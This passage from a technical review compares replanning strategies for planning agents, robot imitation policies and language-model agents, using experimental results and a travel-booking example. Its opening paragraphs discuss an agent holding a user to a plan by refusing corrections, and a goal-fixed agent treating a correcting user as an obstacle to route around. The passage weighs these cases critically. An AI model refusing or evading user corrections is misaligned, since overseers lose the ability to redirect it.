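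In Strotz's model, people who reconsider a plan confirm it only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Others may want to bind themselves in advance, like Odysseus, who asked his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. An AI agent could hold a user to a plan in the same way. But a user who writes "not today" may be procrastinating or may have fallen ill, and the agent may have no way to tell which. It would be safest for an agent to refuse corrections only when the user has clearly asked for this beforehand and a wrong refusal would do little harm.

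These arguments don't justify fixing the agent's goal. An agent committed to a plan keeps to a list of actions, while an agent committed to a goal can change its actions to reach the same end. The repair robot, for example, gives up its plan to replace the tube but still repairs the display. An agent with a fixed plan stops when the plan fails, but an agent with a fixed goal and changeable plans looks for a way around each obstacle, which may be a user trying to correct it. A goal is also much harder to inspect than a plan. A person can read five planned bookings in a minute, but can't foresee everything an agent might do to get someone to Boston by noon.

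## The case for replanning only when something triggers it

Bratman and colleagues' repair robot keeps its plan unless it finds a good reason to change it. Advocates of triggers would make this habit a rule, with the agent replanning only after a specified event, such as a failed step. This avoids most replanning, but the agent will miss any problem its triggers don't cover.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

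Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, and Marc Ringuette introduced a simulated world called Tileworld in 1990. An agent carries tiles across a grid to fill holes, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

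Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, later ran similar experiments on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent scored by reaching holes before they vanished. The world changed between 1 and 80 times as fast as the agent moved, and making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28. At that rate, a hole lasted for roughly 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, so a bold agent could easily head for a hole that had already vanished. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most because it planned before every move.

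In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed. The most committed agent scored higher at every rate, and commitment helped most at intermediate rates. At the slowest and fastest rates, the difference could have been chance. In slow worlds, there was enough time to think anyway. In the fastest ones, both agents failed at nearly everything, and ignoring a new opportunity did more harm.

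Pollack's committed agents ignored new options that conflicted with the current plan unless an option looked important enough to set off an override, which is a trigger in the sense used here.

Thinking time also matters for language models. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, tested agents that rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and storms. Most such simulators pause while the model thinks, but theirs could keep running. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77% of the objects' value when the fire paused, the most of any model, but 10% when the fire kept burning while it thought. GPT-3.5, an older but faster model, fell only from 65% to 44%.

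### Choosing when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent uses a cheap estimate to decide whether reconsidering is worthwhile. It reconsiders when

(distance to the current hole) > (average distance to a point on the grid) / (expected number of new holes since it last reconsidered)

Suppose the current hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. If the agent expects one new hole, it keeps going, because 6 is less than 10. If it expects two, it reconsiders, because 6 is more than 10 / 2 = 5.

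When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered sooner when planning was slow, because more could change while it planned.

However, Schut and Wooldridge told the agent how often holes appear, and that rate never changed. They left agents that learn the rate themselves for future work. An agent that books travel would have to estimate how often flights sell out, and a bad estimate would make it reconsider too often or too rarely.

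### Event-triggered MPC

Engineers have a version of MPC that replans only when the system departs from its predicted path. It works as follows:

1. The controller measures the state, solves for the best plan, and stores both the actions and the states it expects them to produce.
2. It applies the next action and measures the state again.
3. If the measured state is within a set distance of the predicted one, the controller returns to step 2 and applies the next stored action. If not, or if the plan has run out, it returns to step 1.

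In the doubling example, suppose disturbances of up to 0.01 arrive at every step and the controller replans only when the deviation exceeds 0.1. While it follows the stored plan, each deviation doubles and a new disturbance adds to it, so the largest possible deviations over the first four steps are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15. The controller therefore carries out at least four actions before replanning. With the right terminal cost and a long enough plan, the system settles within about 0.21 of the target. Replanning at every step would keep it within 0.016, but would require solving at least four times as many problems.

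A weaker form of the stability guarantee still holds if the rest of the old plan satisfies the constraints when the controller replans, for the same reason that ordinary MPC tolerates small disturbances. The cost keeps falling from one replan to the next until the system nears the target, where the tolerated deviations can cancel the progress. The system then stays in a region around the target that grows with the width of the band.

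The guarantee fails if the band is too wide. Suppose actions in the doubling example can't exceed 10 and the band is 5. An error just inside the band can grow to 10 before the next check, after which the system can't recover from any further disturbance in the wrong direction. Tube MPC, by contrast, corrects small deviations as they occur.

The controller saves computation but still takes a measurement at every step. This suits language-model agents, because ordinary software can compare a fare with a stored number using very little computation, while a new plan needs at least one call to the model. But the plan has to include predictions for the harness to check, so a list of bookings has to be expanded into entries like "buy the nine o'clock flight, expected fare $300, arriving before noon."

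### FF-Replan and the step that can't be undone

A planner that replans after surprises can do well even if it ignores probabilities. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004. The program treats every action as certain to have its most likely outcome and gives this simplified problem to a fast conventional planner called FF. It follows the resulting plan until something unexpected happens, then plans again from there.

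The competition allowed 30 attempts at each problem. FF-Replan succeeded every time on 12 of the 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where a mistake only causes delay. A later version treats each possible outcome as a separate action that the planner can choose. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at a travel problem in which each leg usually fails and the agent has to keep trying. The first version never succeeded at this problem because it treated every leg as certain to fail and so found no plan.

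Neither version of FF-Replan did well when a mistake could be permanent. On a problem with blocks that may explode, the two versions succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 attempts, although every other planner scored zero. On a driving problem where a flat tyre ends the trip unless the route has spares, each version reached the destination in 7 of 30 attempts, while one rival did so every time. Yoon and colleagues concluded from FF-Replan's overall success that most of the competition's problems made it too easy to recover from mistakes.

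Little and Thiebaux (2007) worked out when ignoring probabilities does harm in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), explains their conditions informally. There must be more than one way to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which way it goes, and it must be able to reduce the risk of a dead end without giving up on the goal. In their example, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. They can call for help, in which case someone will certainly put the ladder back, or climb down alone, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome assumes the climb will succeed and chooses it because it takes fewer steps, even though replanning can't recover from a fatal fall.

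The Boston trip has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the flight costs $300 and isn't refundable, the hotel has a room with probability 0.8, and the user can't go without a room. A planner that assumes the likely outcome rates buying the flight first and reserving the room first equally. If it buys the flight first, it loses $300 in one case out of five, an average of $60. The failed reservation triggers a new plan immediately, but the new plan can't recover the money. If the agent first reserves a room with free cancellation, it loses nothing.

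Replanning after every step wouldn't help, because no new information arrives before the agent pays for the flight. The agent has to consider before paying what could go wrong afterwards. A check is worth making if

(chance that it reveals a problem) × (loss that it prevents) > (cost of the check)

A reliable check of the hotel is worth up to $60 here. If the airline would cancel the ticket for a $25 fee, the check would be worth only $5. A trigger can apply this rule by firing before an expensive, irreversible step instead of after a failure.

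Yoon and colleagues tried a related remedy. Their prototype simulates each available action many times, uses FF-Replan to continue from each result, and compares the average outcomes. It did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on a later set of exploding-block problems.

### Repairing a plan

Once a trigger fires, the agent can plan from scratch or repair only the part of the plan that no longer works. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared the two approaches when something unexpected happened in the world and when the goals changed. The repair method kept more of the old plan than planning from scratch did, and could also find a new plan more efficiently.

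"Stability" here means the similarity between the new plan and the old one. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains that the term was borrowed from control theory by analogy. A plan can be stable in this sense and still lead away from the target. One simple measure counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If the nine o'clock flight to Boston sells out and the agent replaces it with the ten o'clock one, the count is 2. If it also changes the return flight, the count is 4.

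Small changes give the user less to reapprove and are less likely to disrupt arrangements other people have built on the plan. Repairing a plan also makes an agent less likely to switch back and forth between two plans of nearly equal value. But an agent that always repairs may keep bookings that no longer make sense, such as a Boston hotel after the meeting moves to Chicago. In the worst case, repairing a plan also takes as much computation as making a new one.

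### What different triggers miss

A failed tool call is the easiest trigger to implement, because the tool reports the error. FF-Replan is stricter and replans whenever the resulting state differs from the expected one, even if the action appeared to succeed. The other triggers in the table are meant to detect trouble before a step fails.

| Trigger | An error it can miss | A possible false alarm |
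|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | The agent buys a valid ticket for the wrong day | A website times out once |
| Staleness score | The only suitable flight sells out and nothing else changes | Many fares change on flights the agent doesn't need |
| Low model confidence | The model is sure of a wrong address | Two flights are equally good |
| Disagreement between plans | Both plans rely on the same wrong date | Two hotels are equally good |

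A staleness score measures how much has changed since the agent made its plan. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the score is a weighted sum of the time that has passed, how far the robot has moved, changes in the objects, and changes in the fire, flood or wind. The robot discards its plan when the score reaches a threshold. The weights determine which changes can trigger a new plan. If a travel-booking agent gave ten details equal weight and replanned only when three had changed, a sold-out flight alone would not trigger a new plan. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem by giving valuable objects more weight.

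When the simulator kept running while the models generated their output, the robot that used a stored plan saved 40% of the objects' value on average across the three hazards. The best agent that called a language model for each decision saved 25%. The comparison shows the benefit of planning several steps ahead and making fewer calls, but not how much the staleness score contributed.

Some robot systems replan when the model seems unsure of its next actions. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, lists signals these systems use, including the model's confidence and the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different actions. Goyal objects that these signals measure the model's certainty about its own output, not whether a small error in its actions will grow. A model can be quite confident in a movement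 that turns a slight misalignment into a dropped part. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, accept that such triggers can improve performance, but point out that the triggers don't address why robots that replan very often can do badly.

Another signal on Goyal's list is agreement between blocks of actions that the model plans over different horizons. An agent could similarly compare its current plan with a fresh one and investigate if they differ. A difference can reveal that the plans are guesses, but the agent has to generate a second plan to find out whether it needs one. Two plans from the same model are also likely to contain the same mistakes.

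Zheng and colleagues add a reviewer that can catch some of what a score misses. While the robot acts, a language model uses the latest observations to check whether the current action still makes sense, so the robot doesn't have to stop and wait. The model can detect a blocked path or a more valuable object nearby. Adding the reviewer to the stored plan raised the average from 40% to 44%. Like the other triggers, though, the reviewer checks the action against the agent's existing goal.

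Suppose the user's company has two offices in Boston and the agent books a hotel near the wrong one. Every tool call succeeds, and the fares and rooms match the plan's predictions. The model is confident because it found a real address, and a second plan based on the same notes uses that address too. No trigger fires, and the booking looks sensible to the reviewer.

A message from the user can trigger replanning after this kind of mistake, and the harness can detect the message without judging whether the plan is going well. But the user will write only if they notice the mistake, and they may not notice it until they arrive. This is another reason for the agent to check with the user before paying, and to show them the hotel's address and the office it has assumed.

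## Do small errors shrink or grow between observations? Evidence from robots

An agent can safely carry out several steps without a new observation if small errors shrink in the meantime, but not if they grow. Robots offer the most direct test, because a researcher can take one trained robot, change only its execution horizon (the number of actions it carries out before replanning), and count how often it succeeds. In many of these tests, the robot succeeded more often when it carried out several actions between observations than when it replanned at every step.

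### Robots that copy people

In imitation learning, a person typically operates a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions. A model then learns to predict the actions from the images and becomes the robot's policy. The policy estimates what the person would have done, rather than minimising a cost function as an MPC controller does.

Most of these policies, including π₀, now use action chunking: they predict a block of actions and execute part or all of it before taking a new observation. According to Zeng and colleagues, success typically rises at first as the robot executes more actions before replanning, then falls as it becomes too slow to react. In MPC, by contrast, the fastest replanning usually works best. The initial rise is puzzling because a robot that executes six of its fifteen planned actions often has a higher success rate than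 one that replans after every action, even though it uses the same model and acts on older images.

Researchers have three main explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | How blind execution would help | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | The robot has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes | Better training data should favour frequent replanning |
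| Missing memory | The robot sticks to one course when its latest images fit several | The benefit should vanish if the demonstrator uses no memory or the robot sees more history |
| Inference delay | The robot keeps moving while the model computes | The benefit should vanish in a simulator that waits for the model |

The simulators in Zeng and colleagues' experiments pause while the model computes, and blind execution still helped. Inference delay therefore can't explain the simulated results, although it matters on real robots. In their real-robot experiments, Zeng and colleagues skipped the first 180 milliseconds of each new plan to account for the time since the robot took its images.

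### How replanning can make errors compound

A policy that copies a person learns what to do in the situations that person encountered. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly different situation, where the policy may make a larger one. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study when a robot can keep errors from growing this way by executing several actions without using new observations.

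They assume that the system dampens errors without any feedback from the policy. Take two runs of the same system, one with states x and actions u, the other with states x′ and actions u′. The assumption is that

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ Cρᵗ⁻¹|x(1) − x′(1)| + C × (sum over k from 1 to t − 1 of ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ|u(k) − u′(k)|)

where C is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. In words, the effect of a different start or a wrong action may grow at first, by a factor of up to C, but its upper limit then falls by a factor of ρ at every step. A robot arm can behave this way if the policy tells it which position to move to and a fast low-level controller moves it there. After one wrong command, the next still sends the arm to the right place.

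Even in such a system, a flawed policy can make errors grow by reacting to them. Suppose that an error halves at each step if the robot does nothing:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

The demonstrator always stayed at x = 0 and applied u = 0, so the recordings don't show what to do anywhere else. The policy has wrongly learned to push away from the target with u = 0.7x. It also predicts that the error will halve at each step, so its planned pushes are 0.7x, 0.35x, 0.175x and so on.

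| Execution horizon | Error after one block | Error after 12 steps, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 89 |
| 2 | 0.95x | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.65x | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.41x | 0.7 |

Every block of actions starts with a harmful push. In a longer block, later pushes are weaker and the system's own damping has time to shrink the error. A robot that replans at every step keeps starting new blocks, so it repeats the most harmful push each time.

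Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let L limit how sharply the policy's action can change with the state. If the executed block has length ℓ with

ℓ > log(a polynomial in L and C) / log(1/ρ)

then the robot's total squared deviation from the demonstrator is at most a constant times the policy's squared prediction error on the demonstrator's own states. The constant doesn't depend on the length of the task. Without chunking, the deviation can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that dampen errors. The proof requires the policy to be stable in the system as the policy predicts it, as in the example above, but the prediction doesn't have to be accurate. It does require the robot to execute the block. Predicting many steps and executing one gives no such guarantee.

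In the main test, a simulated robot had to hang a tool on a stand. The demonstrator was a program without memory, and the policy received the full state of the simulation. Success still rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer blocks of actions. But chunking badly hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, as the theory suggests.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the demonstrations. The researcher adds random noise to some of the demonstrator's actions as the robot carries them out, but records the actions the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how to recover from small mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with these demonstrations and under smoothness conditions, the upper bound on the robot's deviation grows only in proportion to the length of the task, even if the robot replans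 at every step.

### When the demonstrator remembers and the robot doesn't

Zeng and colleagues argue that blind execution mainly makes up for policies' lack of memory. Most policies receive only the latest one or two images, while a person also remembers what they have just done and what they meant to do next.

Suppose a person always pauses for ten steps to line up a part before inserting it. The ten images look the same, and the insertion follows only the last of them. A policy that sees only the current image can learn only that insertion comes next about a tenth of the time. If it replans at every step and inserts with a probability of 0.1, it has a 12% chance of still waiting after 20 steps. In practice the problem is worse, because a policy that repeats a movement once tends to keep repeating it. A robot avoids the problem if it plans the whole pause and the insertion as one block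 and carries it out without checking new images.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table, pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear, and doing kitchen chores. The policies saw two images, planned 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. Some policies learned from people and others from automated demonstrators that used only the information the policy received. In the kitchen task, the policy was also given the order of the chores, which would otherwise have been hidden.

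On all four tasks, a medium execution horizon worked best with human demonstrators, while replanning at every step was best or close to it with memoryless programs as demonstrators. People and programs differ in more than memory, so Zeng and colleagues also added memory to the table-leg program, which then followed hidden plans, waited up to 16 steps before moving on, and sometimes repeated its alignment movements. With this change, a medium horizon worked best again.

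The robots' failures fit this explanation. Short-horizon robots repeatedly lined up the table leg without inserting it, or switched from one kitchen chore to another and finished neither. Long-horizon robots more often missed the socket or failed to react when the table top slid away.

### Giving the robot more history

If missing memory is the problem, a robot that sees more past images should be able to replan often without dithering. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions to execute per plan fell from six with two images to one or two with 16 or 20. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with memory, the best two-image policy executed six actions per plan and succeeded 90.6% of the time. The best policies with 12 to 20 images executed fewer than four and reached 93.2%.

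Zeng and colleagues also tried two tasks on real robots: tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle, and sliding a paper slip into a bag barely larger than the slip. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Task and images seen | 2 actions per plan | 4 actions per plan | 8 actions per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, 2 images | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill, 8 images | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill, 12 images | 75% | 70% | 60% |
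| Paper slip, 2 images | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip, 8 images | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip, 12 images | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Both robots did best executing eight actions per plan when given two images, and two actions per plan when given eight images. The jump from 50% to 90% on the pill task is unlikely to be chance alone, but the best results on the paper task, 80% and 85%, differ by only one trial. These tests didn't include replanning after every action, so the evidence for that comes only from the simulations.

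More history can also make performance worse. Both real robots did worse with 12 images than with eight when executing two actions per plan, probably because a policy with more inputs needs more training data. In one simulated version of the pushing task, longer histories lowered success substantially, though they still shifted the best results towards shorter horizons. Zeng and colleagues suspect that success fell because the plain graphics made different situations look alike.

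### Compounding error against missing memory

Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With 100 demonstrations, even a policy that copied a memoryless program performed best when it executed four actions per plan. With 200 or more, the advantage of executing several actions without a new observation disappeared, and adding more data made little further difference. So compounding error seems to matter most when training data is scarce.

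They also collected failed attempts, had the demonstrator show how to recover, and retrained the policy. Three rounds of 40 corrections slightly shortened the best horizon for the memoryless demonstrator and didn't noticeably change it for the one with memory. This counts against compounding error as the main cause in that task. But corrections from a demonstrator who relies on memory contain the same ambiguous pauses as the original recordings, so retraining on them couldn't have removed the ambiguity.

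The tool-hanging result is evidence that missing memory isn't the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues used too few demonstrations (50 or 100), or that filtering the demonstrations introduced hidden information. The demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successes may have made the choices in the remaining data depend on things the policy couldn't see. Nobody has directly tested either suggestion on the tool-hanging task, so the disagreement remains open for small datasets.

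In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) complicate both accounts. They built policies that choose a new action at every step but always from an image several steps old. On average across 90 simulated tasks, these delayed policies matched or beat chunking. So, at least on those tasks, a robot can get the benefit of chunking without committing to a block of actions.

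An old image can still supply some of the missing memory. In the human demonstrations, the image from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current image did, perhaps because people take time to react. Using old images also limits compounding error, since a mistake takes several steps to affect the policy's input. On some other tasks a fixed delay wasn't enough to match chunking, but a randomly varied delay matched it in every setting Lazzati and colleagues tried. They compare this to combining several models that each use images of a different age.

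### What happens to a single error

These studies infer what errors do from how often robots succeed. Goyal measured the errors themselves in twelve simulated tasks. At thousands of points, Goyal added a random error to one action, about as large as the policy's typical mistakes, and compared the result with an undisturbed run. In one version the robot carried out the following actions blind, and in the other it replanned at every step. Goyal then fitted a growth rate λ to the distance between the two runs:

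log(distance after j steps) ≈ constant + λj

A point counts as stable if, at the fitted rate, the error would at least halve over the measurement window, and unstable if it would at least double. In both cases, the rate must also stand out clearly from the noise. All other points count as unresolved. The table gives the percentages for blind execution starting from points in the demonstrations.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unresolved, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
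|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Hanging a tool | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| Making coffee | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Opening a cabinet | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 23.3 | 74.4 |
| Range over all twelve | 0.0–5.5 | 67.4–95.6 | 3.2–31.3 | 0.0–6.2 | 14.2–53.7 | 40.1–84.7 |

Errors rarely shrink over either 8 or 24 steps. The share of unstable points is much higher over 8 steps because errors tend to grow quickly at first and then level off. A result can therefore be "unresolved" over 24 steps even when the error grew early and never went away.

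The growth is mild, however. At the median rate, an error would grow by 87% over 24 steps in the tool-hanging task and by 18% in the coffee-making task. In the doubling example, where λ is 0.69, it would grow to about 17 million times its original size over the same 24 steps.

Where an error grew during blind execution, replanning often stopped the growth but almost never made the error shrink. In the ten tasks that had a trained policy, Goyal found between 3 and 88 stable points per task with replanning, and hundreds that weren't stable. The policies had learned from ordinary demonstrations, which contain few recoveries. Goyal recommends training them on disturbed states, much as Zhang and colleagues do by adding noise.

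The chunking theorem is also hard to apply to these measurements because it assumes one damping rate ρ for the whole system, while Goyal found that growth rates vary widely even within a task. The theorem also requires very long blocks when errors shrink very slowly. With L and C fixed, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the minimum block length about 69 times greater. Errors that level off over 24 steps don't disprove damping, since they might fade later, but they give little reason to rely on it within a short block.

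Goyal measured the spread of one error at a time, not whether the robot completed its task. A robot can succeed without shrinking every error if the errors stay small enough for the task. This may be why frequent replanning worked well in Zeng and colleagues' experiments even though Goyal seldom saw it shrink an error.

Goyal also trained a model to recognise, from camera images and the robot's joint readings, the points where blind execution is unstable. It often identified these points correctly but was much worse at estimating how fast errors would grow. Unlike a trigger based on the policy's confidence, such a model could be used to make the robot observe more often when errors are likely to grow.

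### What carries over to other agents

Any agent that replans without a record of its intentions may dither as these robots do. Suppose the harness shows a travel-booking agent only the current web page. The agent opens one hotel's page, leaves to compare it with a second hotel, and then leaves that page to compare the second hotel with the first. Replanning less often would make this loop less likely. Giving the agent a note that it has compared both hotels and chosen the first would prevent the loop and still let it check for new problems at every step.

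Most language-model agents have the transcript of their earlier steps, so they are more like Zeng and colleagues' long-history robots. They can still lose track of what they intended if the harness shortens the transcript or keeps the actions without the reasons for them.

Frequent replanning can also fail in agents that don't copy anyone. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade et al., 2026) describes planners that aim to reach a goal exactly at the end of each plan. If such a planner replans before the plan ends, it postpones the deadline, and the robot may never arrive, much like the controller in Teel's example.

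On a block-pushing task, one search-based planner succeeded in 34% of trials when it replanned after every five actions and in 90% when it replanned after every 25. Bansal and colleagues trained a different controller to reach the goal as early as the training examples did and then stay there. Over eleven sets of 50 trials, it averaged 94.5% when it replanned after every five actions and 87.5% after every 25. They didn't give the search-based planner this objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its 34% result was due to the moving deadline.

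The growth rates and the best block lengths don't carry over, because they depend on physical motion and on how much the robot does in one step. Zhang and colleagues also note that theory predicts errors will compound much less when an agent chooses among discrete options, such as words, than when it controls continuous movement. A travel booking lacks the damping that brings a robot arm back into position. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the mistake stays until someone corrects it, and the agent may go on to book a hotel and a taxi for the same wrong day.

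## How often language-model agents should replan

The robot results don't settle how often language-model agents should replan, because most of these agents can see their earlier steps. Differences between harnesses also make agents hard to compare. Four recent studies avoid the second problem by keeping the model and its tools the same and changing how the agent plans.

### A full plan, revised when a step fails

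Otani and colleagues compared agents that plan every tool call at the start with agents that choose one call at a time. The agents answered about 3,000 questions by searching databases or Wikipedia. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions and examples, apart from the request for a whole plan or a single action. The full-plan agent made a new plan only when a call failed, which usually meant it returned no valid result.

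When the full-plan agent replans, it sees everything it has done and found so far, just as the step-by-step agent does. The experiment therefore varies how soon the model uses its observations. The table shows averages over the five sets of questions.

| Model | Correct, full plan | Correct, step by step | Tokens read, full plan | Tokens read, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 68.1% | 21,600 | 47,100 |
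| GPT-5-mini | 75.7% | 75.0% | 16,200 | 44,700 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 71.6% | 17,000 | 34,600 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.2% | 69.1% | 16,400 | 52,700 |

For three of the four models, accuracy was about the same, and the full-plan agent read between a third and half as many tokens. Much of the difference came from sending the tool descriptions again at every call. Caching would reduce the difference in price.

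The averages combine results that differ widely. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, Qwen3 scored 61.5% step by step and 51.7% with a full plan. On GrailQA, a set of database questions, Gemini-3-Flash did better with a full plan, scoring 84.5% compared with 69.1% step by step. Part of its trouble when working step by step was that it repeated calls with the same inputs, which it did on 29% of the GrailQA questions, compared with 2% when it used full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to write out all its remaining steps is more likely to change its approach than one that only has to produce the next call.

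They also made the tools harder to use, for example by requiring exact database terms or returning only the top search result. Accuracy usually fell by similar amounts for both kinds of agent. Both also did worse on questions that needed longer chains of calls.

These tasks suit a full plan well. The databases didn't change while the agent worked, the calls only read information, and an empty result was an obvious reason to replan, though a plausible wrong answer would have gone unnoticed. For the Boston trip, the results support planning the flight and hotel searches together, but they are little evidence of how to handle the payments.

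### Writing a new plan every few steps

In *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, did best in two games described in text when it planned every few steps. In one game, the agent must reach a target in a network of points but can see only the nearby connections. In the other, a simplified version of Minecraft called Crafter, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. The model played 100 rounds of each game at each planning frequency.

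The table gives scores for Crafter, including those of a smaller model that received further training.

| Model | When it plans | Score | Tokens written per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no further training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no further training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no further training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
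| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, examples, then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, examples, then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

In every row, the agent received a new observation before each action and could react to it. "Every 4 steps" refers only to how often it wrote a plan. The agent was therefore closer to a tube MPC controller, which keeps its plan but responds to every measurement, than to a robot that carries out four actions without new observations. The result is a reason to rewrite plans less often, but not to observe less often.

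Paglieri and colleagues describe the choice with a formula for the planning advantage, the average improvement from writing a new plan:

A = average of [V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

V is the total future reward the agent can expect when it follows a plan. The agent should replan when A is greater than the cost of planning:

C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise, where C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

C_tokens is the penalty for writing the plan, C_latency is the penalty for the delay, and C_noise is the penalty for instability, meaning the harm done by changing course too often. C_noise grows with f, the frequency of planning, and falls as Q, the average quality of the plans, approaches 1. The constant k sets its scale. If plan quality is the same, C_noise is four times as large for an agent that replans at every step as for one that replans every four steps.

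Nobody measured the harm from instability directly, but the network game gives some evidence of it. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent backtracked, meaning it went straight back to the point it had just left. The agent that planned at every step backtracked more and reached the target less often than agents that planned less frequently. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

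The planning advantage can be negative because the new plan may be worse than the old one. Suppose the new plan is equally likely to be 6 points better or 8 points worse. An agent that always switches loses 1 point on average, while one that can compare the plans and keep the better one gains 3. Good's theorem and the stability of suboptimal MPC both depend on the option to keep the old plan. In these experiments, each new plan replaced the old one.

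The games paused while the model was thinking, so delay did no harm. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that outside such games, replanning becomes slower and less predictable as the record of the task grows.

The best frequency also depended on the model, so no single frequency is likely to suit every agent. The small Llama model's performance in Crafter fell sharply as it planned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network game when it planned often than when it planned once or not at all, perhaps because the game was simple enough for it to solve without writing a plan.

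### Learning when to replan

Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the 8B model on 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. During this second stage, the model learned to plan less often and write shorter plans.

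The small planning agent's final score was slightly higher than the best 70B agent's, and it wrote 85% fewer tokens. However, the small model had trained on Crafter and the large one had not. The fairer comparison is with a small model that received the same training without plans, which scored 0.298 to the planning agent's 0.387. The planning agent needed the examples to gain this advantage, and with reinforcement learning alone it did worse than the agent that never planned.

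An agent can also wait for a trigger before replanning. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replanned when the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In one setting, it replanned about twice per episode and scored 1,533, compared with 43 replans and a score of 1,490 on a fixed schedule, and 119 replans and a score of 1,480 when a separate language model decided when to replan.

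Written plans are also useful because a person can replace them. When a person wrote the plans for the trained Crafter agent, it completed the game by collecting a diamond, which no agent had done alone. This took about 20 attempts, and Paglieri and colleagues present it as a demonstration, without a success rate.

When Paglieri and colleagues penalised their agent for every token of planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans and scored about as well. Training an agent to save tokens may therefore remove the text that lets people see what the agent intends and redirect it.

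### Assuming what the agent can't see

An agent often has to plan before it knows all the relevant facts. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares bold and cautious agents. Bold agents assume the missing facts, plan all the way to the goal, and replan when the environment rejects an action. Cautious agents plan only as far as their observations allow.

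In one test, the agent had to fetch a coin from a named room, one of nine, without knowing how the rooms were connected. Some bold agents also received statistics, such as one room being west of another 83% of the time. The table gives averages over three models and 100 problems for agents that wrote their actions directly. The mixed agent started boldly and turned cautious after a set number of failures.

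| Agent | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Bold, no statistics | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Bold, with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Mixed, with statistics | 100% | 1.05 | 2.87 |

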